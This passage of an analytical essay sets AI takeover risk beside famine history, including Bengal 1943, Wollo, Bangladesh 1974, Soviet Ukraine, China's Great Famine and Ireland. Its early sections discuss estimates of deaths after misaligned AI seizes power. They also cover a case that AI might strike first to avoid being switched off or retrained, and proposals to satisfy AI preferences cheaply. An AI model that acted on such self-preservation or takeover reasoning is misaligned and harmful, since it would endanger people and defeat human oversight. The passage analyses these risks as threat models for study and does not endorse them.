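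But an AI might not be able to use distant stars when it decides what to do with the Earth. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, about 1,300 per square kilometre, humanity would still occupy roughly 5 percent of the planet's ice-free land. An AI that cared only about the next ten years would lose almost 1 percent of that time to a month's delay, over eight million times more than a billionth. Keeping people alive would therefore be a much greater sacrifice for an AI in a hurry than for a patient one that could eventually use the whole universe.

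Mohseni points out that growth makes people easier to provide for but doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to provide for them. Such an AI wouldn't provide for people even if doing so took almost no resources.

### How many people might die after a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the combined effect of these considerations. Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and that they did not gain it through deals that they mostly honour. Greenblatt guesses that about half of all living people would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent.

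| Cause | Chance that a large part of humanity dies | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 8% | 4% | No separate estimate |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No separate estimate | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | No separate estimate | About 25% | About 50% |

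Industrial expansion is the cause closest to famine. AI systems that built as fast as they could might heat the oceans or strip the land of living things, killing people as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

The estimate for this cause depends on a few guesses. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares a little or because other beings, perhaps aliens, would reward it for doing so. He then gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 percent chance that people are spared, which Greenblatt raises to 75 percent because the motive might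 be strong or the AI might not want to expand quickly.

One reader who accepts the reasoning puts the chance of any such motive at only 10 to 15 percent. Replacing 85 percent with the midpoint of that range, 12.5 percent, gives a 10 percent chance that people are spared, so the result depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Greenblatt fairly calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. They are more useful for showing which guesses matter than for their final estimates.

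Slight motives to spare people would do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. A weak AI might kill many people because it could not otherwise be sure of winning, and it would care more about winning than about sparing them. Greenblatt therefore expects more deaths during the takeover itself if the AI systems are less powerful.

One critic of the estimates thinks a takeover would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, which would give the AI a reason to kill them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths rise very fast. The critic adds that AI systems might not weigh tradeoffs calmly at all, since today's systems often seem erratic when they defy people. The critic therefore expects about 89 percent of people to die if a takeover happens,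 compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

The point about collapse has force for essentials, because a city without power soon loses its water and food deliveries too. The point about resistance is weaker. An AI that had already taken over completely might contain resistance without killing everyone, and it would have the most to lose from a war in the early stages, when people could still fight effectively.

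In some of these outcomes, people could survive but have little else. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might destroy the natural world and house them in a shelter. They would get food every day, but only as charity, which Osmani does not count as an entitlement.

### Rights for AI systems as a basis for trade

Some writers want to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace before any takeover. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law pushes people and AI systems towards war. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds unwanted goals in it will switch it off or retrain it. A capable AI could foresee this and try to attack first, and people could foresee that attack.

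They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A treaty not to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war would also control the courts.

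Ordinary contracts are small enough for courts to enforce, so Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make them. The systems would also need the rights to own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and each side might gain 3 units. After 1,667 such deals, each would have gained more than the 5,000 units it could get by attacking.

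Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would in general just require more deals. This understates the problem, because if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less to the AI than the one before, all future deals together are worth 3,000 (3 divided by 0.001), and no number of extra deals will raise the total to 5,000. Trade is the better choice for the AI only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per deal. That allows a discount of about 20 percent a year with one deal a day, but less than 1 percent a year with one deal a month. A small chance that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the AI expects to go on needing people.

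They acknowledge that peace depends on neither side knowing when trade will end. If both knew, each would plan to attack just before the other did.

The trade could run out in several ways. People could sell the AI their land and minerals, but only once. They could sell skills that machines lack, until machines acquired them. After that they would have to rely on comparative advantage, the principle behind Smith's case for human jobs. Salib and Goldstein accept the same exception as Smith, that an AI limited by energy will take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also exclude from their argument AI systems powerful enough to reliably defeat humanity, since such systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

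The evidence cited to show that trade prevents violence comes from relations between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade reduces conflict between groups that both still have something to offer, but it doesn't show what happens after one group has nothing left to sell.

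Property rights for AI systems would not protect people from hunger caused by lawful purchases. A system with money and the right to buy land could outbid farmers for it without breaking a contract. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems an unrestricted right to copy themselves, which would slow such buying, but a few rich systems could still raise the price of food. Barnett, who supports their proposal, would combine property rights with some continued human control.

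### Whether AI goals can be satisfied

The disagreement over leverage and care depends most on whether an AI would ever have enough resources. Mohseni assumes that it would not, and that the value an AI gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit.

Mohseni tested how much this assumption matters by solving the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, first with a goal whose value grows with the AI's capability and then with one whose value does not. Trade alone kept people at their former welfare in about 37 percent of the combinations with either goal. With the first goal, another 42 percent required near-perfect alignment, meaning an α of at least 0.9, while none did with the second. Where AI was highly independent, strong in bargaining and dangerous in a conflict, the typical alignment required was 0.98 with the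 first goal and 0.51 with the second. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts, but the contrast shows that the need for near-perfect alignment comes entirely from the assumption about goals.

An AI with insatiable goals can also help people for a while. Salib and Goldstein illustrate lasting trade with an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Because there are infinitely many, the AI always has a better use for its computing time than looking after servers, so it hires people to do that. But the same goal makes it want people's electricity once it runs short of its own. An AI with modest goals would buy less human labour but would also be less dangerous to people.

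Some researchers hope to build AI that is easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system were misaligned, it might accept a modest, reliable payment instead of attempting a risky rebellion. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers should consider granting an AI's unintended wishes when they are easy to grant, because refusing would needlessly make the AI an adversary. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help, craves high scores, and can't yet overpower its developers.

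Both proposals are most useful while people still have something to offer and can withhold it. They would protect people later only if the modest goals lasted through retraining, copying and competition, but in Mohseni's model the selfish copies would grow faster than the contented ones.

People who want to correct an AI's mistakes, as well as consume what it produces, need the AI to be somewhat aligned with them even if its goals are modest. Mohseni shows that the AI must be more aligned when correction works better, because it has more to lose from overseers who can change what it does. If people value control and consumption equally and would correct the AI half of the time, an AI that could otherwise achieve its goal completely needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept their oversight. If they would correct it nine times in ten, it needs at least 0.64.

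Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing if an AI can get all it wants without touching what they have. But by then the AI might be running the farms and power stations that people depend on. An AI with all it wanted and no interest in people might leave their land alone but stop growing their food.

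## Have people starved while food was available?

An AI that stopped growing food would cause a shortage, and everyone agrees that shortages can kill. Most of the other dangers in the four views arise while food is plentiful. Sen's evidence that people can starve even then comes mainly from three famines, in Bengal in 1943, in the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973 and in Bangladesh in 1974. Critics have disputed his evidence from all three.

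### Bengal and the price of rice

Bengal, then a province of British India, had about 60 million people. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated that 1.5 million of them died, but Sen calculates that the commission's own method gives about three million, or one person in twenty.

Almost three-quarters of Bengal's rice came from a winter crop harvested in November and December. In October 1942 a cyclone struck, heavy rain and a fungus followed, and the winter crop came to 83 percent of the average for the previous four years. Japan had conquered Burma that spring, which ended rice imports from there. The commission concluded that the province had run short of rice.

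Sen added up harvests and net imports from the commission's own data. Supply in 1943 was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 percent above 1941, when there was no famine. After counting wheat and allowing for population growth, Sen found about 9 percent more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941.

A labourer's purchasing power changed far more. The table gives Sen's figures for unskilled farm workers in one district, Birbhum, with December 1941 set at 100.

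| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

People who sold anything other than rice had the same trouble. By the summer of 1943, a barber got less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in 1941.

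Death rates varied by occupation. In five villages of the Faridpur district, a survey found that 40 percent of farm labourers' families had been "wiped off" in 1943, against 6 percent of the families of peasants and share-croppers, who grew rice or were paid in it. Across rural Bengal, fishing families were the most likely to become destitute. The army had removed most larger boats from the coast so that a Japanese invasion force couldn't use them, and many fishermen lost their boats and so their livelihood.

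Sen calls the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine" and traces it to war spending. The government paid for airfields, barracks and munitions partly by printing money. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more money and spent much of it on food, while farm wages lagged behind. Schemes run by employers and the state also guaranteed food to more than a million workers in Calcutta, the centre of war production. From March 1943 the government bought rice for the city at whatever price rural sellers asked, and rural prices shot up.

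A hypothetical district shows how a boom and a small shortfall can combine. It has fifty town households and fifty labourers' households. Each household needs 60 kilograms of rice a month to survive and normally buys 75. The labourers' households have 75 coins each and spend them all on rice. The townspeople can outbid them, so the labourers get only the rice that the townspeople don't buy.

| Situation | Rice for sale | Bought by the town | Left for each labourer's household | Price per kg |
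|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 7,500 kg | 3,750 kg | 75 kg | 1.00 |
| Harvest falls 5 percent | 7,125 kg | 3,750 kg | 67.5 kg | 1.11 |
| Each town household buys 85 kg | 7,500 kg | 4,250 kg | 65 kg | 1.15 |
| Both | 7,125 kg | 4,250 kg | 57.5 kg: starves | 1.30 |
| Both, and each town household stores another 15 kg | 7,125 kg | 5,000 kg | 42.5 kg: starves | 1.76 |

The labourers can survive either the smaller harvest or the boom, but not both together. Neither is therefore the sole cause, and much of the argument over Bengal is about how much weight to give each.

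### The case for a real shortage

Sen's crop figures are weak. In *Professor Sen's version*, the agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick points out that the commission's data came from forecasts officials made by guessing the area planted and the likely yield while the crop was still growing. Such forecasts could not have fully counted what the cyclone destroyed. The comparison with 1941 is also less reassuring because, according to Bowbrick's *The Bengal Famine*, the winter crop of 1940 was so poor that 1941 had shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine, which relief measures contained.

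Bowbrick also used the commission's figures to draw up a running account of Bengal's rice stocks. A condensed version for the two years at issue follows.

| Millions of tons of rice | Year to November 1941 | Year to November 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 2.36 | 0.57 |
| Harvests and imports, less seed | 7.48 | 8.29 |
| Usual consumption | 9.72 | 9.92 |
| Left at the end | 0.12 | −1.06 |

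More rice came in during the second of these years, as Sen says. But if the earlier lean years had used up the stocks, Bengal was still short by about a tenth of what its people normally ate. The whole difference comes from the opening stocks in the first row, which nobody measured at the time. Bowbrick had to assume a figure for them, and also assumed that people ate their usual amount throughout, even in 1941, when food was short. If they ate 5 percent less that year, the shortfall in 1943 would have been nearly half a million tons smaller.

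War spending explains less of the price rise than Sen suggests. The wartime boom started the rise, but most of it came after the damaged harvest. Bowbrick, in *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, notes that living costs in Bengal rose at much the same rate as elsewhere in India, and rose faster only after the cyclone came and trade between provinces stopped. Sen's own price data fit this fairly well. In one Calcutta market, the price of rice rose by a third between December 1941 and September 1942, before the cyclone, and by the following May it was more than four times its December 1941 level.

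Sen attributes much of that later rise to farmers and traders who held back rice in hope of a better price. *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, by the economic historian Ó Gráda (2010), describes an official drive against hoarders that found only 100,000 tons in large stocks, about 1 percent of a year's output. *Markets & Famine*, by the blogger Pseudoerasmus, summarises two further arguments from Ó Gráda's books. If merchants had held large hoards, they should have sold them when a bumper crop came in at the end of 1943, and the price should have fallen unusually far, but it didn't. Too many landowning farmers also sold their land or became paupers for the famine to have been merely a transfer of rice from buyers to growers.

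The drive is weaker evidence than the price. Inspectors counted only stocks of 400 maunds (about 15 tonnes) or more. If each of ten million households had kept back an extra 20 kilograms out of fear, together they would have kept back twice as much as the drive found, and inspectors would have counted none of it. The land sales also have another possible explanation. Sen noticed that many peasants sold more rice than they could spare just after the harvest and had to buy some back later at a much higher price.

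Bengal probably had a real food shortage, though not a huge one. Osmani, who generally defends Sen, thinks Goswami's reconstruction of the food supply comes close to proving it. Bengal also had little food to spare. Ó Gráda estimates that even a normal rice crop of nine million tons provided about a pound of rice a day, or less than 2,000 calories, for each adult man or the equivalent.

Sen and Bowbrick both describe a government that failed to act because officials decided the total food supply was adequate, but they disagree about what the officials missed. Sen says they were so preoccupied with total supply that they overlooked the collapse in what labourers could buy. Bowbrick (2022), in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)*, replies that they ignored signs of a shortage because they preferred to think there was enough, and that they would have imported a million tons if they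 had believed there was a shortage. In July 1943 the war cabinet in London blamed hoarding and offered little more than a token shipment of grain.

Bowbrick sensibly concludes from this that a government unsure whether it has enough food should import more. Unneeded imports waste some money, but a government that wrongly assumes it has enough can't correct the mistake in time, because imports take months to arrive. Sen also wanted more imports, whatever had caused the famine, because a government needs grain in hand to feed people who can't buy it.

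### Wollo and food that went elsewhere

The famine in Wollo, Ethiopia, began with a drought in which the main rains failed in mid-1972 and the spring rains failed almost completely in early 1973. Estimates of famine deaths across Ethiopia between 1972 and 1974 range from about 50,000 to 200,000, and many of the victims lived in Wollo.

Wollo's harvest failed, but Sen claims that Ethiopia as a whole had enough food to make up for it. A government survey in November 1972 rated 65 percent of districts as normal, 14 percent as above normal and 21 percent as below normal, with a third of that last group substantially below. Even if those worst districts had grown nothing, and the other above-normal and below-normal districts had cancelled out, national output would have fallen by only 7 percent. According to UN figures, Ethiopia's food supply per person was about 3 percent lower in 1973 than in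 1972.

Food could have reached the hungry, since Ethiopia's main north-south highway ran through the area where the famine was worst. Early reports of the famine came from travellers whom starving people had stopped on that road to beg for food. Some grain left Wollo for Addis Ababa and Asmara.

Grain prices in Wollo changed little during the famine because hungry people could not buy enough to push them up. In Dessie, Wollo's main grain market, staple grains in the famine year cost between 13 percent less and 10 percent more than their average for 1970 to 1972. Farmers who had lost their crop had also lost the income they needed to buy grain. Herders tried to sell animals, but so many other people were selling that livestock prices fell, even though the drought had killed much of the stock. Farmers dismissed their servants, and townspeople stopped paying women to carry water or brew beer.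 Traders had little reason to bring grain to Dessie, because it would have sold for about the same price as in Addis Ababa and they would have had to pay for the lorry.

The evidence has gaps. The Dessie prices are yearly averages, which could hide a reported brief spike. Osmani notes that later studies found a larger fall in food supply than Sen did. One critic, Devereux, concluded that the shortage itself harmed the better-off victims, while the poorest had lost the means to buy food. But a severe shortage throughout Ethiopia should have raised prices in the markets where people still had money, and Sen found that Wollo's prices were close to those in the capital.

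Relief came late. By November 1973, the government had distributed only 12,000 tonnes of grain in the whole country. Foreign donors sent 126,000 tonnes over the next 13 months, most of it to Wollo and neighbouring Tigray, where the worst was over by then.

### Bangladesh in a year of plenty

The clearest figures are from the 1974 famine in Bangladesh. The country harvested more rice and had more grain per person that year than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Yet rice prices rose by 78 percent between July and October, and at one point soup kitchens were feeding over four million people. The official death toll was 26,000, but the economist Alamgir estimated about a million excess deaths by January 1975.

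The table uses Sen's figures for the three districts that researchers classed as famine districts and for Patuakhali, where output fell the most.

| District | Rice output, 1973 to 1974 | Grain per person, 1973 to 1974 | Rice a day's wage could buy, June to October 1974 | Share of people fed at soup kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mymensingh | +22% | +11% | −70% | 12% |
| Rangpur | +17% | +10% | −58% | 17% |
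| Sylhet | +10% | +3% | −58% | 8% |
| Patuakhali | −33% | −35% | −40% | 4% |

Hunger depended on wages and land rather than on how far the local food supply had fallen, so food sent to the district with the biggest fall would have gone to the wrong place. In villages that researchers surveyed, 88 of every 1,000 people in wage labourers' households died between August and October, compared with 38 in farming households. Households with less than half an acre of land were 165 times as likely to go to a soup kitchen as those with five acres or more.

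People commonly blame the 1974 famine in Bangladesh on floods from June to September, lower imports and interrupted food aid (Elahi, 2016, *Amartya Sen, FAD and the 1974 Famine in Bangladesh*). Sen explains the effect of the floods differently. They came in the busiest months for farm work, so labourers lost their wages at once. They also damaged the winter crop, which would not be ready to harvest until November at the earliest, but people who expected a poor harvest could hold back rice straight away.

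Whether 1974 counts as a year of plenty depends on where the year ends. Sen concedes in a footnote that 1974 changes from a peak to a trough if it includes the flood-damaged harvest at its end instead of the good one before it. People therefore starved before the shortage arrived. Fear of the floods can't be the full explanation, though, because the price of rice had already risen by about 70 percent between December and April, well before the flooding.

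In September and October, when the government most needed imports, it brought in less than a fifth as much grain as in the same months of 1973. It had cancelled orders for lack of dollars, and the United States had threatened to withhold aid. Soup kitchens had to give out very small meals, especially in the worst-affected districts. The famine shows that people can starve while total supply is high, and that a government without its own grain stock can do little about it.

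### What markets did

Markets look less dangerous across a wider range of famines than they do in Sen's account of Bengal. Pseudoerasmus reports that Ó Gráda looked at famines from early modern Europe to present-day Africa and found that markets mostly worked normally unless a war or a government disrupted them. They didn't usually make famines worse, though they didn't relieve them much either. Even Ireland's notorious grain exports in the 1840s helped to pay for cheaper imported maize.

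The Bengal famine supports this in part. In 1942, winter rice cost 14 rupees a maund in Bengal, against about 6 in neighbouring Orissa and 8 in neighbouring Bihar. Traders could have profited greatly by moving rice into Bengal, which would have lowered the price there, but India's provinces had banned grain exports to one another. The central government lifted the barriers in May 1943 but abandoned this policy in July, when prices in the neighbouring provinces had climbed to their legal maximum.

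Railways provide the best evidence that trade saves lives. Burgess and Donaldson, whom Pseudoerasmus cites, found that in India between 1860 and 1920, poor rains greatly raised the risk of famine in districts without a railway. That effect almost disappeared once a railway reached a district.

People in Wollo, however, starved despite a good road. The difference is probably that traders respond to prices, which rise only if hungry people, or someone buying for them, still have money. Markets are good at moving food to places that are short of it and can pay, but they also move food past people who can't pay. The Indian railway study is consistent with this.

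### War, theft and disease

Some critics object to Sen's approach as well as to the figures. As Osmani acknowledges, it defines every famine as an entitlement failure, whatever the cause. No famine can therefore count as evidence for the theory, and the interesting claim is the factual one that famines sometimes occur without a large fall in the food supply.

War is hard to fit into Sen's entitlement approach. Kula, a critic, argues that wars and political turmoil cause most famines, so anyone trying to predict a famine should watch for conflict instead of falling incomes. An army that burns a harvest does destroy entitlements, but describing it that way adds little. Theft, which Sen set aside, and deliberate starvation are even harder to fit into the approach.

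Disease is a more serious omission. Alex de Waal, who studied famine in Sudan, found that deaths had little to do with which groups had lost access to food. Crowding, bad water and flight from home mattered more. Similarly, in Bengal hunger was worst in the late summer and autumn of 1943, but deaths peaked in December, as cholera, malaria and smallpox spread through a weakened population. Osmani accepts that the entitlement approach can explain how a famine starts but not how many people it kills. Clean water and vaccination can therefore save many lives even before people regain their incomes.

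De Waal also saw families choose to go hungry so that they could keep their animals and seed for the following year. If they had sold these, the families would have starved later, so they weren't really free to eat. But going hungry made sense only because they expected to farm again.

### How small a fall was enough

Bangladesh in 1974 is the only one of the three cases in which people starved without any fall in the food then available, and even there a poor harvest was coming. Ó Gráda, quoted by Pseudoerasmus, thinks that such "pure" entitlement famines are rare and that scholars influenced by Sen have paid too little attention to supply. The record supports this view, and there is little evidence that famines commonly occur when food is abundant and expected to stay so.

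The size of the shortfalls is more informative. The critics put Bengal's at about a tenth. If everyone had shared it equally, a man who lived on a pound of rice a day would have lost about 45 grams, or three tablespoons of uncooked rice. On Sen's figure of a twentieth, he would have lost half of that. Bengalis were already so thin that even this would have done harm, but it is hard to see how it could have killed three million people. They died because some people lost almost nothing while others lost three-quarters of what they could buy.

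### What carries over to production run by AI

Sen wrote about rice and drought, so any comparison with AI is an inference. The closest parallel is between war spending in Bengal and machines' demand for land and energy. In both cases, buyers with money from outside the local economy bid up the price of something whose supply can't grow quickly, and other buyers' wages don't keep up.

The parallel could understate the danger. A soldier or munitions worker can eat only so much rice, however well paid, which is why the townspeople in the invented district stop at 85 kilograms. A company that can turn electricity into profit has no such limit and will keep buying until the price is too high for it to profit from more. But war workers bought the rice itself, whereas the company would compete for the land and energy used to produce it. Food prices would therefore probably take years to rise, not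 months, and a government would have longer to react.

Wollo is a better guide to a region that loses its jobs. Food prices there barely moved. Shops in a town without wages might likewise keep prices low for a while, then close as suppliers sent food to places with customers. A government watching only food prices would see no sign of trouble, but it would have a better chance of noticing if it compared prices with wages. In Birbhum, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy had fallen by more than 60 percent in November 1942, around eight months before the worst of the starvation. It then recovered for a time, so even this warning would have been easy to dismiss.

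The comparison fails for households that are not poor. A family that spends four-fifths of its income on food can't keep up its diet if prices rise by more than a quarter. A family that spends a tenth could pay five times the old price and still have half its income for everything else. Most households in rich countries have spare income of this kind, and many also have savings and a claim to benefits. People who already face acute hunger do not. But spare income doesn't help much against the loss of a whole wage, which is what full automation threatens.

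Recovery might also be harder for workers whose jobs had gone to machines. In Bangladesh the famine eased in November, when prices fell and the next busy season on the farms began. Families who had kept their tools and seed could use them again. Workers replaced by machines could survive a bad year and still find no work afterwards.

Bengal's landowners had little need for the many farm labourers who died in the famine of 1943. At the end of that year, they still found enough workers to harvest the largest rice crop the province had ever grown.

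## Have rulers who controlled food fed people who could not remove them?

In a centrally planned economy, one authority controls the whole food supply, which no landowner in Bengal did. Such economies are therefore the nearest precedent for production run by a single AI system or a few owners. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that famine killed about seventy million people in the twentieth century, over 60 percent of them in centrally planned economies.

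Rulers who control food can let people starve for different reasons. Some miscalculate, and would have fed people if they had known the facts. Others know the facts but won't pay for relief. Still others want people to go hungry, because hunger breaks resistance or wins a siege. Better information can help only in the first case.

### Grain collection in Soviet Ukraine

In the late 1920s the Soviet leadership planned to pay for new factories with grain. From late 1929 it forced peasants to merge their family farms into collective farms. By the summer of 1932 almost 70 percent of Ukraine's rural households belonged to one. Planners in Moscow gave each province a procurement target, the amount of grain it had to hand over for the cities, export and central reserves. They intended the targets to leave peasants with enough food to be able to work.

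The most cited estimate of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–33 is seven million, though others range from 5 to 10.8 million. Between 2.6 and 3.9 million of the deaths were in Ukraine. Soviet officials published exaggerated harvest figures, so *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the real harvests from a report that only the highest officials were allowed to see.

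| Ukraine's grain | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, millions of tons | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Taken by the state, millions of tons | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Share taken | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The state took less grain each year, but its share of the harvest grew. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had about half a kilogram of grain per person a day, while official Soviet guidelines put their needs at 0.78 kilograms. If the state had collected only enough to feed Ukraine's own towns, everyone in the republic would have had 0.79 kilograms. That leaves no margin for spoilage, but the guidelines allow for heavy labour, and people can survive on less. The other Soviet republics had about a kilogram per person a day without any Ukrainian grain, so nobody elsewhere needed it to survive.

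Among Soviet provinces that grew the same amount of grain per person, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths in 1933. Markevich and colleagues found this when they tested whether Ukraine suffered most simply because it was a grain region with a bad harvest. They compared 19 provinces of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, counting Ukraine as one province, using death rates from 1923 to 1940 and the 1926 census. They estimated that a province of only Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with none, when the normal death rate was 21 per 1,000. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, a bigger harvest did not mean fewer deaths.

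The link between Ukrainian population share and famine deaths holds when Ukraine is left out, and it also appears between districts of the same province. It does not appear in the 1892 famine under the tsars, which counts against the idea that Ukrainian villages were always more vulnerable to famine. About half of the effect came from grain collection. Other things being equal, the state took 18 percentage points more of the harvest from an all-Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. In January 1933 the Soviet government also closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants leaving, and death rates were sharply lower just across the border in Russia.

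Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics. These percentages are less certain than the overall pattern, because no records show deaths by ethnicity. In the same calculation for missing births, bias against Ukrainians accounts for 54 percent of Ukraine's loss.

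Control over production made the grain easier to take, because an official can empty one collective barn more easily than a hundred private ones. Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* describes an earlier study by Naumenko, which found that within Ukraine, more collectivised districts had higher death rates than less collectivised districts with similar land, past yields and weather.

### Whether Stalin meant Ukrainians to starve

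Historians still disagree about intent. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum describe the famine as government terror against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame a fall in production, along with policies that they think were not aimed at Ukrainians. Nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians.

The planning documents narrow the disagreement. Targets published in 1928 would have left an all-Ukrainian province with 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than a non-Ukrainian one with the same production target, or about a third of what a person needs. If harvests had been as large as the planners hoped, people would still have had enough. Moscow may therefore have intended only to take more grain from Ukrainians than from others, and then kept doing so when the harvest failed. Markevich and colleagues hold the leadership responsible either way. For them, the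 open question is when it decided to let people die.

Soviet leaders could not easily claim ignorance of the famine, because news of starvation had reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest. In August 1932 Stalin worried in a letter that the government "could lose Ukraine", and in May 1933, with the famine at its worst, he accused peasants of waging a "silent war" against the state. Ukraine received about 15 grams of food aid per person a day in 1932.

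### China's fixed quotas

The Chinese state modelled its grain collection on the Soviet system. China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. By then the state had banned private grain stores and food markets. Peasants ate in communal kitchens, could not move away, and lived on whatever was left after the state collected its grain each November.

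In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied, the harvest fell by 13 percent between 1958 and 1959, while the share the state took rose from 19 to 24 percent. The countryside still kept an average of 2,329 calories per person a day. Meng and colleagues estimate that people needed 804 calories a day to survive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy children. The survival figure looks very low, but the average was well above even the higher figure. Tens of millions of people could therefore have starved only if some villages were left with far less than others.

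Death rates were also higher in provinces that grew *more* food per person. Meng and colleagues propose that this happened because the state fixed each region's quota in advance, based on the harvest it expected. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the expectation rested on figures at least two years old. In an example from Meng and colleagues, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain, and the quotas are set to share the expected harvest equally. The last row is added here for comparison.

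| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left if harvests fall by a fifth | 94: starves | 107 | 134 |
| The same poor harvest, shared equally | 112 | 112 | 112 |

When harvests fall by a fifth, the region with the best land loses the most grain. Its quota doesn't fall to match, so people there starve while people in the city eat as much as before, even though there is enough food for everybody.

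Meng and colleagues then compared each province's actual harvests from 1954 to 1964 with those the state would have expected. Deaths rose when harvests fell short of expectations, and they estimate that the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. Politics could explain much of the rest. Another study they cite attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to provincial leaders who carried out the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of rapid industrialisation, with unusual zeal.

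The quotas were rigid partly because Beijing didn't trust its officials. Village leaders could understate a harvest to keep more grain for the village, or overstate it in the hope of promotion. Fixing quotas in advance removed the reward for lying, but it also meant that a truthful report of a bad harvest didn't lower the quota. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about famine at a party meeting in Lushan. Mao dismissed him, and that autumn the state collected more grain than the year before.

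The government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the deaths had occurred, and ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain back to the villages. It then cut procurement from almost 30 percent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. Later falls of 5 to 10 percent in output per person caused no famine. A government that nobody could vote out learned to leave a margin for error, but only after millions of people had died.

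China's famine looks mainly like a miscalculation, which the leaders made much worse by punishing the people who tried to correct it. It is hard to see what they could have gained by starving the people who died. Most were peasants, whose support had brought the Communist Party to power, and many lived in its leaders' home provinces.

### Ireland under a distant parliament

The Irish famine began when a plant disease destroyed about a third of the potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846. Some three million of Ireland's eight and a half million people ate little besides potatoes. By 1852 about a million people had died and at least another million had emigrated.

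Keeping the grain that Ireland exported during the famine would not have replaced the lost potatoes, although the exports became a symbol of British cruelty. In 1847 Ireland imported about six times as much grain as it exported. But in 1846 exports still exceeded imports, and most of the imported maize did not arrive until the following spring. An export ban could therefore have saved lives that winter if the government had also bought the grain for people who had no money.

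The British government ran Ireland directly, and its relief policy changed repeatedly. Robert Peel's government bought American maize in 1845 and sold it cheaply. The next government preferred to leave the food trade alone and offered paid work on roads. By March 1847 about 700,000 people were doing this work, many of them too weak to earn enough to feed their families at famine prices. The government then switched to soup kitchens, which fed around three million people a day that July.

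The soup kitchens showed that the state could feed the hungry at modest cost, but the government closed them within months. It made local taxpayers in Ireland pay for relief, though many of them were close to ruin, and a new rule denied help to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre. To get food, a smallholder had to give up the land that fed the family in good years, which in Sen's terms was their endowment. The British government spent about £8 million on the famine, much of it as loans, compared with the £20 million it had spent in the 1830s to compensate slave owners.

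British ministers knew that people in Ireland were dying, so this was more neglect than miscalculation. Few historians think the government wanted a famine, though some officials welcomed the chance to clear away small farms. Britain had elections, an opposition and a lively press, but Ireland elected only about 105 of some 650 members of parliament, and hardly any of the starving could vote. Most of the voters who could have punished the government lived in Britain, and many resented paying for relief.

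### Elections and newspapers

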